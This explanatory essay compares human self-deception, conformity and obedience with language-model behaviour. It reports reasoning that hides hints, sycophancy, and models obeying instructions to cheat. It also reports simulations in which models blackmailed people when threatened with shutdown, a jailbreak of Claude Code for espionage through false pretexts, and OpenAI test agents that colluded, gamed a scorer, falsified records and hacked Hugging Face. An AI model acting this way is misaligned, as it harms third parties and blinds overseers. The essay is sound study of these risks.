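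The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

Anthropic's researchers ran this experiment with six kinds of hint in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tried the same kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. Hints given in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on the model's size.

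DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit, he defined acknowledgment more broadly, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

He also scored the same answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models judged the unclear cases.

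| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
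| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as an expert's opinion or pressure to be consistent. For the professor's opinion, this holds only when Claude judges the reasoning. The word search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model never gives his opinion as the deciding reason for its answer. Claude's stricter test is closer to what faithfulness means, but the two methods' rates differ by 43 points on the same answers, which is a good reason not to rely on any single rate.

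People who see only a model's final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with only 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

Some researchers doubt that the experiment measures faithfulness at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at one option and find an argument that then decides its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Young chose settings that reduce this variation, but he ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches he counted may have happened by chance. In those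 cases, the model had no influence to acknowledge.

### Preferences that arrive through a tool

The hint experiment puts the hint in the user's message, but AI agents also read emails, files and notes through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied clues from such sources in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models questions that invited a stance, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received a clue to the user's preference, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as a series of emails, from which they had to infer it.

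For answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought included a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference. They also recorded it less often when the clue came through a tool rather than a message, even though the text was identical. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning had an effect of at most 7 points.

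The share of answers that follow a preference silently is

silent share = share that follow it × (1 − share of those that record the decision).

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a model's answers follow the user's preference and 40% of those record the decision to do so. Then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, or 30% of all answers, follow the preference without recording that decision.

Some of these silent matches may be coincidences. The answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, but each preference had only two sides, so a model that ignored the clue would also match it often. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without a clue, but they couldn't eliminate it.

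Evidence about the leading commercial models is less complete. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published a full set of faithfulness tests for their models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

An explanation can leave something out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer to predict its next one. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer, which is another AI model, then predicts what it will decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation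 provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when those models were stronger. The students in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment had no such advantage over outsiders in most of their judgments. The two experiments used very different tasks, so they can't establish that models explain themselves more accurately than people explain themselves, but they are evidence against the assumption that a model's account of itself must be worse than a person's.

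*From Plausible to Actionable* considers it unlikely that such explanations come from genuine introspection. That may be right, but an explanation can improve predictions even if it doesn't come from introspection.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one hypothetical case, GPT-5.2 controlled a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

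This looks like a person giving a respectable principle for a choice he made on other grounds. However, the models' errors generally don't fit the pattern Trivers's theory predicts for people, that their reports should be least accurate where the truth is most embarrassing. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues concluded that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated reasons into words. Young's results are also evidence against Trivers's pattern in models, since the models were relatively open about using an answer that someone had obtained without permission.

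### Designed minds and trained models

Yudkowsky and Sotala had in mind an AI that engineers design deliberately, with parts whose purpose they understand. Yudkowsky also discussed AI that engineers might breed, but not AI that learns from human writing. Large language models learn from text written by people with evolved biases. To continue a politician's memoirs convincingly, a model has to learn how politicians excuse themselves. It can therefore learn the patterns of self-deception without the evolutionary history behind them. Similarly, the models that Cheung and colleagues tested showed a stronger form of the human preference for inaction.

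Later training could also recreate something like Trivers's three conditions. Developers often reward answers that people like, which can favour a pleasing answer over an accurate one. The chain of thought is a little like the face in his argument, because it gives an outward sign of what the model is about to do. Davies and Bearman warn that a model penalised for particular content in its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. Trivers described a similar process, in which people who are good at spotting deceit make it worthwhile for others to show fewer signs of it.

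Training can also make a model's reports more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues tested which changes to a prompt would alter each model's answers, then trained the model on the results. The models became better at predicting their own behaviour, even for kinds of prompts that weren't in the training. Results were mixed when the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. Still, nobody could train a person this way, because it would take thousands of verified facts about what caused her past decisions.

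Human self-deception has causes that a designed mind could lack, but today's models are not designed in that sense, and their accounts of themselves are often incomplete. Their advantage over people is that researchers can test those accounts experimentally and sometimes improve them.

### Whether critics ask more of machines than of people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued that the common objection to relying on AI systems that can't explain their decisions rests on a double standard. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons that a lawyer can dispute, such as the defendant's history of missing court dates. Nobody asks for an account of what happened in the judge's brain, and the judge couldn't give one. Zerilli and colleagues argued that AI should meet the same standard as people, by giving reasons in terms of goals and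 evidence instead of a technical description of every internal step.

The experiments on stockings and faces support the premise that people's stated reasons are often unreliable. The hint experiments had no human participants, so they don't show whether people or models give less reliable reasons. A model that acknowledges 70% of the hints that influence it may be more or less open than a student who has heard the professor's opinion. Researchers would have to give people the same questions and hints to find out.

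Even if people and models were equally unreliable, a higher standard for models could still be reasonable. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, argued that some situations call for one. One reason for a higher standard is that a popular model reaches far more people than any judge. Another is that people have a lifetime's practice at judging other people's excuses, but not a machine's. If Sotala is right about human-centric bias, they will judge both by the same signs, and a model's fluent explanation may seem more sincere than it is.

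A higher standard is also easier for a model to meet than for a judge. As in the résumé tests, the model's developer can rerun a case with only the name changed and publish the results, without relying on the model's explanation.

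## Conformity and obedience in people and in language models

The shoppers who misjudged the stockings did so alone. In a group, people may also err by dropping a correct answer to match a wrong one that everyone else has given. They may know that the group is wrong and still agree with it aloud.

### Lines on a card

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, which was very easy to judge. Each participant sat with six to eight others, whom Asch had told to give the same wrong answer on certain trials. The participant heard most of their answers before giving one.

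Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the trials in which the majority answered wrongly, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). Many accounts instead cite about 32%, from his 1951 report. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists describe human nature, points out that 68% of answers were therefore independent. About 75% of participants followed the majority at least once.

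The majority had much less influence when it wasn't unanimous. If a single confederate gave the correct answer, conformity fell from about 32% to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026).

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 people at the University of Bern, each placed with five confederates. The confederates gave a wrong answer on six of the ten trials, and participants followed them 33% of the time. Almost nobody made a mistake when the confederates were right. Another group of participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. A franc is a small reward, so the experiment can't show what people would do if more money were at stake.

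The same participants also answered five political questions after hearing the confederates' unanimous opinion. When the confederates supported giving trade unions more power, 72% of participants supported it too, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Participants answered aloud in front of strangers, so some may have kept a different opinion to themselves.

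### Shocks on instruction

A malicious person can make use of people who conform, even if they wish nobody any harm. An official who wants to drive a minority out of a town needs clerks to draw up lists and drivers to take people away, and most of these clerks and drivers may have nothing against the victims. If enough of them refuse, the official can do little damage.

In an experiment at Yale University, published in 1963, Stanley Milgram tested how far people would go when instructed to hurt someone. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the procedure. A volunteer, the "teacher", saw a "learner" strapped into an apparatus like an electric chair, then sat in another room at a panel of 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The experimenter told the teacher to give the learner shocks, supposedly as part of a study of punishment and learning. The learner was an actor and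 received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall. The experimenter urged reluctant teachers on with phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue." All 40 volunteers went up to 300 volts, and 26 went on to 450.

Milgram suggested that obedience might be an impulse strong enough to override "training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct". Psychologists still dispute this reading. Some volunteers may have doubted that the shocks were real. Others may have continued because they believed in the research and trusted the experimenter, who had told them that the shocks caused no permanent damage. If trust is the explanation, a malicious leader has to persuade people that the cause is good as well as give orders. Obedience was common but not automatic, since 14 of the 40 volunteers refused to finish.

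### Models among wrong peers

A language model has no reputation to protect and no reason to fear a group's disapproval. Whether it gives in to group pressure anyway has become a practical question now that AI agents work in groups, and some have already joined an attack together. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 models with public weights on science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line test. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a fresh session and included answers they had written for seven other "participants", who all chose the same wrong option.

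In some trials they also divided the participants into two arbitrary groups, Blue and Green. The table shows the results alongside those from people. The human figures for groups come from a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which used different groups and a different task from most of the models' trials.

| Who gives the wrong answer | People who follow it | Models that answer at once | Models that reason first |
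|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with no groups | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Everyone except one correct peer, with no groups | 5.5% | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| Everyone, all from the participant's own group | 58% | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Everyone, all from the other group | 8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The models followed a unanimous majority less than half as often as people did, and reasoning before answering halved their rate. A single dissenter stopped most of Asch's participants from conforming but made no difference to the average model. Models with 27 billion parameters or more conformed slightly less when one peer was right. Smaller models mostly kept following the wrong answer until the correct peers nearly outnumbered the others.

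The human and model averages aren't strictly comparable, because most of the questions given to the models weren't about lines. On the line task, five of the 12 models conformed more often than Asch's participants. All five were small, and small models do poorly on the task even when they answer alone.

Labels could also push models' conformity above the human rate. In one condition, the researchers told the model that it and the wrong majority had a safety credential, such as having passed an audit, while the one correct peer did not. Models that answered immediately then followed the majority 35.8% of the time. The models could not check the credential during the session, so anyone able to write the same claim could have influenced them as much.

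The 12 models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model was asked 100 times to fill a gap in a sentence, to measure how often it preferred each word. For a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless". The model then had to choose one of four words, two candidates and two fillers, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all chosen the candidate it preferred less.

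When that candidate was another word the model often used, one other participant raised the word's share of the model's answers by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. With ten participants, a word that the model had never written but that was close in meaning to the word it used most often gained 30 points, while a word with a very different meaning gained none.

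These models therefore did not make the mistake Asch's experiment is famous for, which is endorsing a plainly wrong answer. Changing from one good word to another is hardly a mistake, and giving some weight to other people's choices is often sensible. The result is closer to the one for the Swiss political questions, which had no correct answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could use this openness to move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. They didn't test such a series, so the danger is still hypothetical.

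### Agreement with the user

In most conversations, the user is the only other participant. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes it from human flattery, which is deliberate and has a purpose, as when a courtier praises the king's poem to get a post. A model flatters because its training favoured agreement over criticism, and it will do so with every user and on every subject.

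*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from 11 models with advice from professional columnists and the replies that Reddit users had voted highest. Of the human responses that took a clear position, 39% endorsed what the person asking had done. The models' rate was 47% higher, but it is unclear from the preprint whether this means 47 percentage points, which would make the rate 86%, or a relative increase, which would make it about 57%.

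The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a quarrel and the community decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. Strangers on Reddit are also unusually blunt. A friend or an employee might flatter as much as a model does, so comparing models with them would better test whether AI worsens the advice people get.

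The effect on users is easier to judge, because Cheng and colleagues measured it with random assignment. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers set the model either to endorse the user's actions or not to. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the flattering version more and thought its answers were better.

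That preference gives developers a commercial reason to leave sycophancy in place. The experiment measured intentions immediately after a single conversation, so it is unknown whether people went on to apologise less. The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may flatter more or less. But the human and machine weaknesses clearly reinforce each other here, because users want to hear that they were right and models have learned from people like them to say so.

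### Five judges or one judge five times

People who conform still differ from one another, so if they write down their answers before hearing anyone else's, many of their mistakes cancel out. Copies of one AI model don't have these differences, and a company can run thousands of them at once.

Suppose that five judges vote on whether an applicant is honest, that each is wrong 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are:

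10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The panel errs in about 6% of cases, much less often than any of its members. If the judges were replaced by five identical copies of a program that is also wrong 20% of the time, the copies would always agree, so the panel would be wrong in 20% of cases. The four extra votes would make the verdict seem more certain without making it more accurate.

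Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong, but so were pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

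Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions themselves, because a well-written wrong option tempts people too. Human errors would therefore also match more often than chance, but Kim and colleagues had no human participants to compare with the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a rough comparison. Three models, including GPT-4o, predicted the outcomes of 568 events, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Earlier research on human forecasters, who answered different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

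If forecasters are equally accurate, a standard formula converts a correlation *r* into the number of independent forecasters that a group of *n* is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. Adding more models at the same correlation could never raise that number above 1.3 (1 ÷ 0.77), while the limit for people would be 5.

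A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

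When language models share errors, the same applicant can be wrongly rejected by every firm that uses them. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the 20% must be weak candidates whom human recruiters would also reject everywhere, so the gap overstates the harm. Still, an applicant whom one recruiter misjudges may be judged fairly by the next, and this is less likely if the next firm's model makes the same mistake.

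Soffer and colleagues recommend that AI agents commit to an answer before they see anyone else's. This is good advice against conformity, and it would have helped Asch's participants too. It doesn't help with identical copies, which would make the same mistake even when answering independently. One advantage of uniformity is that a developer who finds the mistake can correct it in every copy at once.

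### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had a language model play 100 participants in Milgram's obedience experiment, and 75 of them went on to the last switch. The study tested how well the model imitated people, so it gives little evidence of what a model would do if it received a bad instruction itself.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people are more dishonest when they delegate to AI. Participants saw a die roll and reported the number. They earned one cent for reporting a one and up to six cents for reporting a six, so they could earn more by lying.

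About 95% of participants were honest when they reported ten die rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to state a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is two, report six". About half were honest when they chose example data to train the machine. Only about 15% were honest when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get the lie they wanted without spelling it out.

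In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with about the same share for both kinds of agent. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. But many of the 975 human agents reported the rolls honestly, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions.

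Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which people declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The models complied with instructions to cheat fully in about 60% of cases, less often than in the earlier task. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of these instructions across the two tasks.

The researchers also tried three warnings, placed either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. One was a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting outright. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating when given any of the three. In the die-roll task, the three other models still cheated in most cases unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the user's message. Relying on such prohibitions is awkward because a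 developer would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a separate rule against it.

All four models are now old, and the stakes were only a few cents. Developers train models hardest to refuse serious crimes, so a model that falsely reports a die roll may still refuse to help with a poisoning. The motive for lying to gain six cents is also greed at most, so the study isn't evidence about how many people would use AI out of malice.

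Machines may remove one restraint on malice, the need for other people's cooperation. Suppose a manager needs three employees in turn to falsify a record, and each agrees 40% of the time, the top of the human range. If they decide independently, the probability that the fraud succeeds is 0.4³, or about 6%. With three AI agents that each comply 95% of the time, it is about 86%. If the agents are copies of one model and receive the same instruction, it may be close to 95%, because whatever persuades one will probably persuade them all.

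Every instruction to cheat in the study came from a person, which fits Cerf and Waytz's point that humans press the buttons. But a machine's lack of malice offers little reassurance if it also lacks people's reluctance to help with wrongdoing. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on AI systems that betray an organisation's trust, Martin and Mercer (2025) note that the most dangerous human insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. They suggest that a model's intent may similarly lie in its instructions. An outsider may need only the right wording to direct a model, without having to find a person willing to be bribed or frightened.

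## Attacks directed by people and attacks by AI agents that no one ordered

An AI agent that follows a dishonest instruction does harm that a person chose. Writers argued for years about whether AI could also do serious harm that nobody chose, but they had few real cases to study. By late 2026, there were detailed accounts of both kinds of attack.

### Whether harm requires malice

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, believes that people who fear AI mistakenly picture it as a mind like their own. In the magazine's pages in July 2024, he gave seven reasons to doubt that AI threatens human survival, several of which concern motives. He argued that emotions are products of evolution. An animal that meets a predator has no time to calculate the odds, so fear makes it run or anger makes it fight. Computers did not evolve this way, and their designers have no reason to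 give them emotions. Shermer also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that predictions of an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker thinks a machine could be very good at solving problems and have no wish to dominate anyone. The science writer Michael Chorost, whom Shermer also quoted, went further and said that a machine without feelings can't want anything.

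Torres (2017) answered an earlier version of this argument in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Builders who clear land for a suburb don't hate ants, but they destroy ant colonies because the colonies are in the way and the builders are much more powerful. Harm doesn't require feelings, since a bulldozer has none and can still wreck a street if someone jams its throttle forward.

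In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell explained how a machine could develop a dangerous aim that nobody gave it. A machine will fail at its task if someone switches it off, so staying on becomes a subgoal of whatever goal people gave it. The same reasoning applies to gaining resources or information, and none of it requires an instinct for survival or power.

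Like Shermer and Pinker, Torres and Russell don't expect machines to feel hatred. But people often cause harm without hatred. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river may have nothing against the people downstream. Shermer and Pinker give good reasons to expect no malice from machines, but they need a further argument to show that machines will cause no harm.

Russell's claim that these subgoals will follow from any objective is also too strong. A chess program has an objective but has never tried to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can only move pieces. For a harmful subgoal to arise, the system must also be able to act in the wider world, the harmful step must help it reach its objective, and its training must not have ruled that step out.

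Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, trace harmful behaviour to the text that language models learn from. They discuss simulations, including some by Anthropic, in which models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals conflicted or when someone threatened to shut them down. The contracts, treaties, lawsuits and histories that models learn from describe people bargaining and threatening each other. Sornette and colleagues treat blackmail as an extreme form of trade, in which one side demands something for its silence and the other would be badly hurt by refusing. Most human writing is cooperative, so models usually cooperate, and later training strengthens the habit. This training makes coercion less likely but doesn't remove the pattern, and a model may still use it when it has power over someone and few other options.

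If this explanation is right, it undermines the argument from evolution, because a machine with no evolved drives still learns from people who have them, much as it may learn their self-deception. But the explanation is hard to test against Russell's. People use threats because threats often work, so a model that copies people and a model that looks for an effective step may do the same thing.

### A forecast that people would be the problem in 2025

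In *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence*, published in WIRED in December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI risks in 2025 would arise "not from AI acting on its own" but from what people did with it. Because the prediction named a year, it made the dispute easier to check.

They expected people to rely too much on AI that usually works, as several lawyers had when they gave courts cases that a chatbot had invented. Others would abuse AI that works well, for instance to make sexual images of real women. Powerful people would also find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Institutions would use AI that was unfit for its purpose. The Dutch tax authority, for example, had used an algorithm to find child welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of parents, and the scandal brought down the government.

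Only the abuse of working AI involves an intention to harm or deceive. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot's citations has made a mistake, and so has an official who trusts a bad algorithm. Narayanan and Kapoor count these mistakes as misuse along with deliberate abuse, so their forecast would have come true even in a year with no malicious use of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast did fairly well for 2025. People were in charge of that year's best-documented AI cyberattack from start to finish. A harder case is a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide, which Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions. If the allegation is true, the harm came from what the chatbot said, and nobody had set it up to say such things. Eight states sued OpenAI with similar allegations in October 2026, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI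 to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Narayanan and Kapoor could describe these as cases of relying too much on AI. But if misuse covers every harm that involves a user, their forecast is true by definition, as is Cerf and Waytz's point about who presses the buttons.

The advice in their title has no end date, but the prediction covered a single year. Just over six months after that year ended, AI agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to.

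### Spies who used Claude

The 2025 attack was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's model that can write and run programs, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

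The group first had to deceive Claude. Its members claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and they divided the operation into small tasks that looked routine. The table shows how the work was then split.

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the organisations |
| Surveying the targets' systems | Nearly all the work | Gave general direction |
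| Finding weaknesses | Found and tested them | Approved each move to an actual break-in |
| Going further inside | Worked out what each stolen password opened | Authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted it and sorted it by value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | All the work | None |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. In another, extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The operator therefore supplied about 3% to 5% of the working time in these steps.

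These shares probably overstate how much of the work the model did. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it would have missed any planning or checking that people did elsewhere. The company also has a commercial interest in how readers see the case, because it argues that the same abilities make Claude essential for defence.

By that estimate, a campaign that used to take 1,000 hours of skilled human work would take 100 to 200, so the same team could run five to ten campaigns in the time it once spent on one. The actual gain was smaller because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the spies had to check everything.

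The malice in this case was entirely human, if stealing secrets counts as harming their owners. People chose the victims and approved the theft. Human error also contributed, since Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the group before it had broken into several organisations. Claude did harmful work that had been falsely described to it. Its unreliability, the main flaw in its spying, helped the victims.

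The Claude campaign is remarkable for how little human labour it took, rather than for how much the spies obtained. Much larger espionage operations had already succeeded without AI agents. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had tampered with software updates from the American company SolarWinds. The White House said in February 2021 that the operation had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

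People kept misusing AI models in this way after agents began to cause trouble on their own. Anthropic published another report on the misuse of its models in September 2026. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists the report under 37 labels of the kind that Anthropic gives to hostile groups.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The tests, from a set called ExploitGym, measured how well AI models could exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent, unreleased research model. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

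The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done and "thought", and a copy of the messages agents had sent each other.

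The trouble began because the people who made the test had mistakenly included some tasks that required an agent to exploit a flaw in a way that was impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks set up a message board to ask for help. More than 50 other agents found it within hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, posting over 70,000 messages and files.

Early on, agents mostly asked each other questions. Later, they worked together on large projects to get a passing mark from the automatic scorer without solving the task. One agent became the main coordinator. During its active periods, it handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Agents also adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other.

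The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part, and roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board related to it. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the runs ended at once, though METR doesn't know why.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Investigators have given different accounts of the motive. Hugging Face's own team believed the intruder was looking for test material and model answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The Romanian site Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), summarising a Fortune article, says the agents attacked to hide that they had cheated. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

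METR's account is the best supported, because Hugging Face could see only what the intruders did on its systems, while METR could also read the agents' reasoning. It also explains why the agents wanted more than the answers. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and knowing how the scorer worked would have helped. Concealment, the motive in the Fortune account, was part of the same effort. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small passages in which an agent had successfully falsified the record of its actions.

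About 700 agents attacked a company to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. They could have submitted their answers on the first evening and passed.

METR's conclusions have limits. A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour, as the experiments with hints showed. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and warned that these agents were often unreliable. METR missed a small fraction of the activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says it would have told readers about any important removal it couldn't describe.

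Nothing in this account suggests malice. The agents had no grievance against Hugging Face, and harming it would not have raised their scores. A fair human comparison is a student who breaks into a professor's office to find out how she marks exams. He doesn't want to hurt her, but he knows he has no right to be there. Similarly, many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. At least one refused to take part after concluding that another agent's plan was malicious.

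The attack therefore supports Russell on the main point. Nobody gave the agents the aim of breaking into Hugging Face. They adopted it as a step towards passing a test, and they needed no anger, ambition or survival instinct to do so, nor the overwhelming intelligence that Torres and Russell had in mind.

The attack also weakens another of Shermer's reasons. He suggested that if machines did develop social emotions, these could include cooperation and even altruism. The agents cooperated well, whether or not they felt anything. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information that would help the others. But this cooperation made the attack possible, and it didn't extend to the company they attacked.

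Pinker argued that people clever enough to build a very powerful AI would not be so foolish as to give it control "without testing how it works". OpenAI's models attacked while OpenAI was testing them. Testing is still the right precaution, but a test can itself do damage when the agents can act on other people's computers.

The case is less useful for judging Sornette and colleagues' argument. The agents' signals and division of labour look learned from human offices, and one agent responded to the discovery of the board with "OH MY GOD!" But the persistent search for a passing score looks more like a product of training by reward.

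### The human mistakes behind the attack

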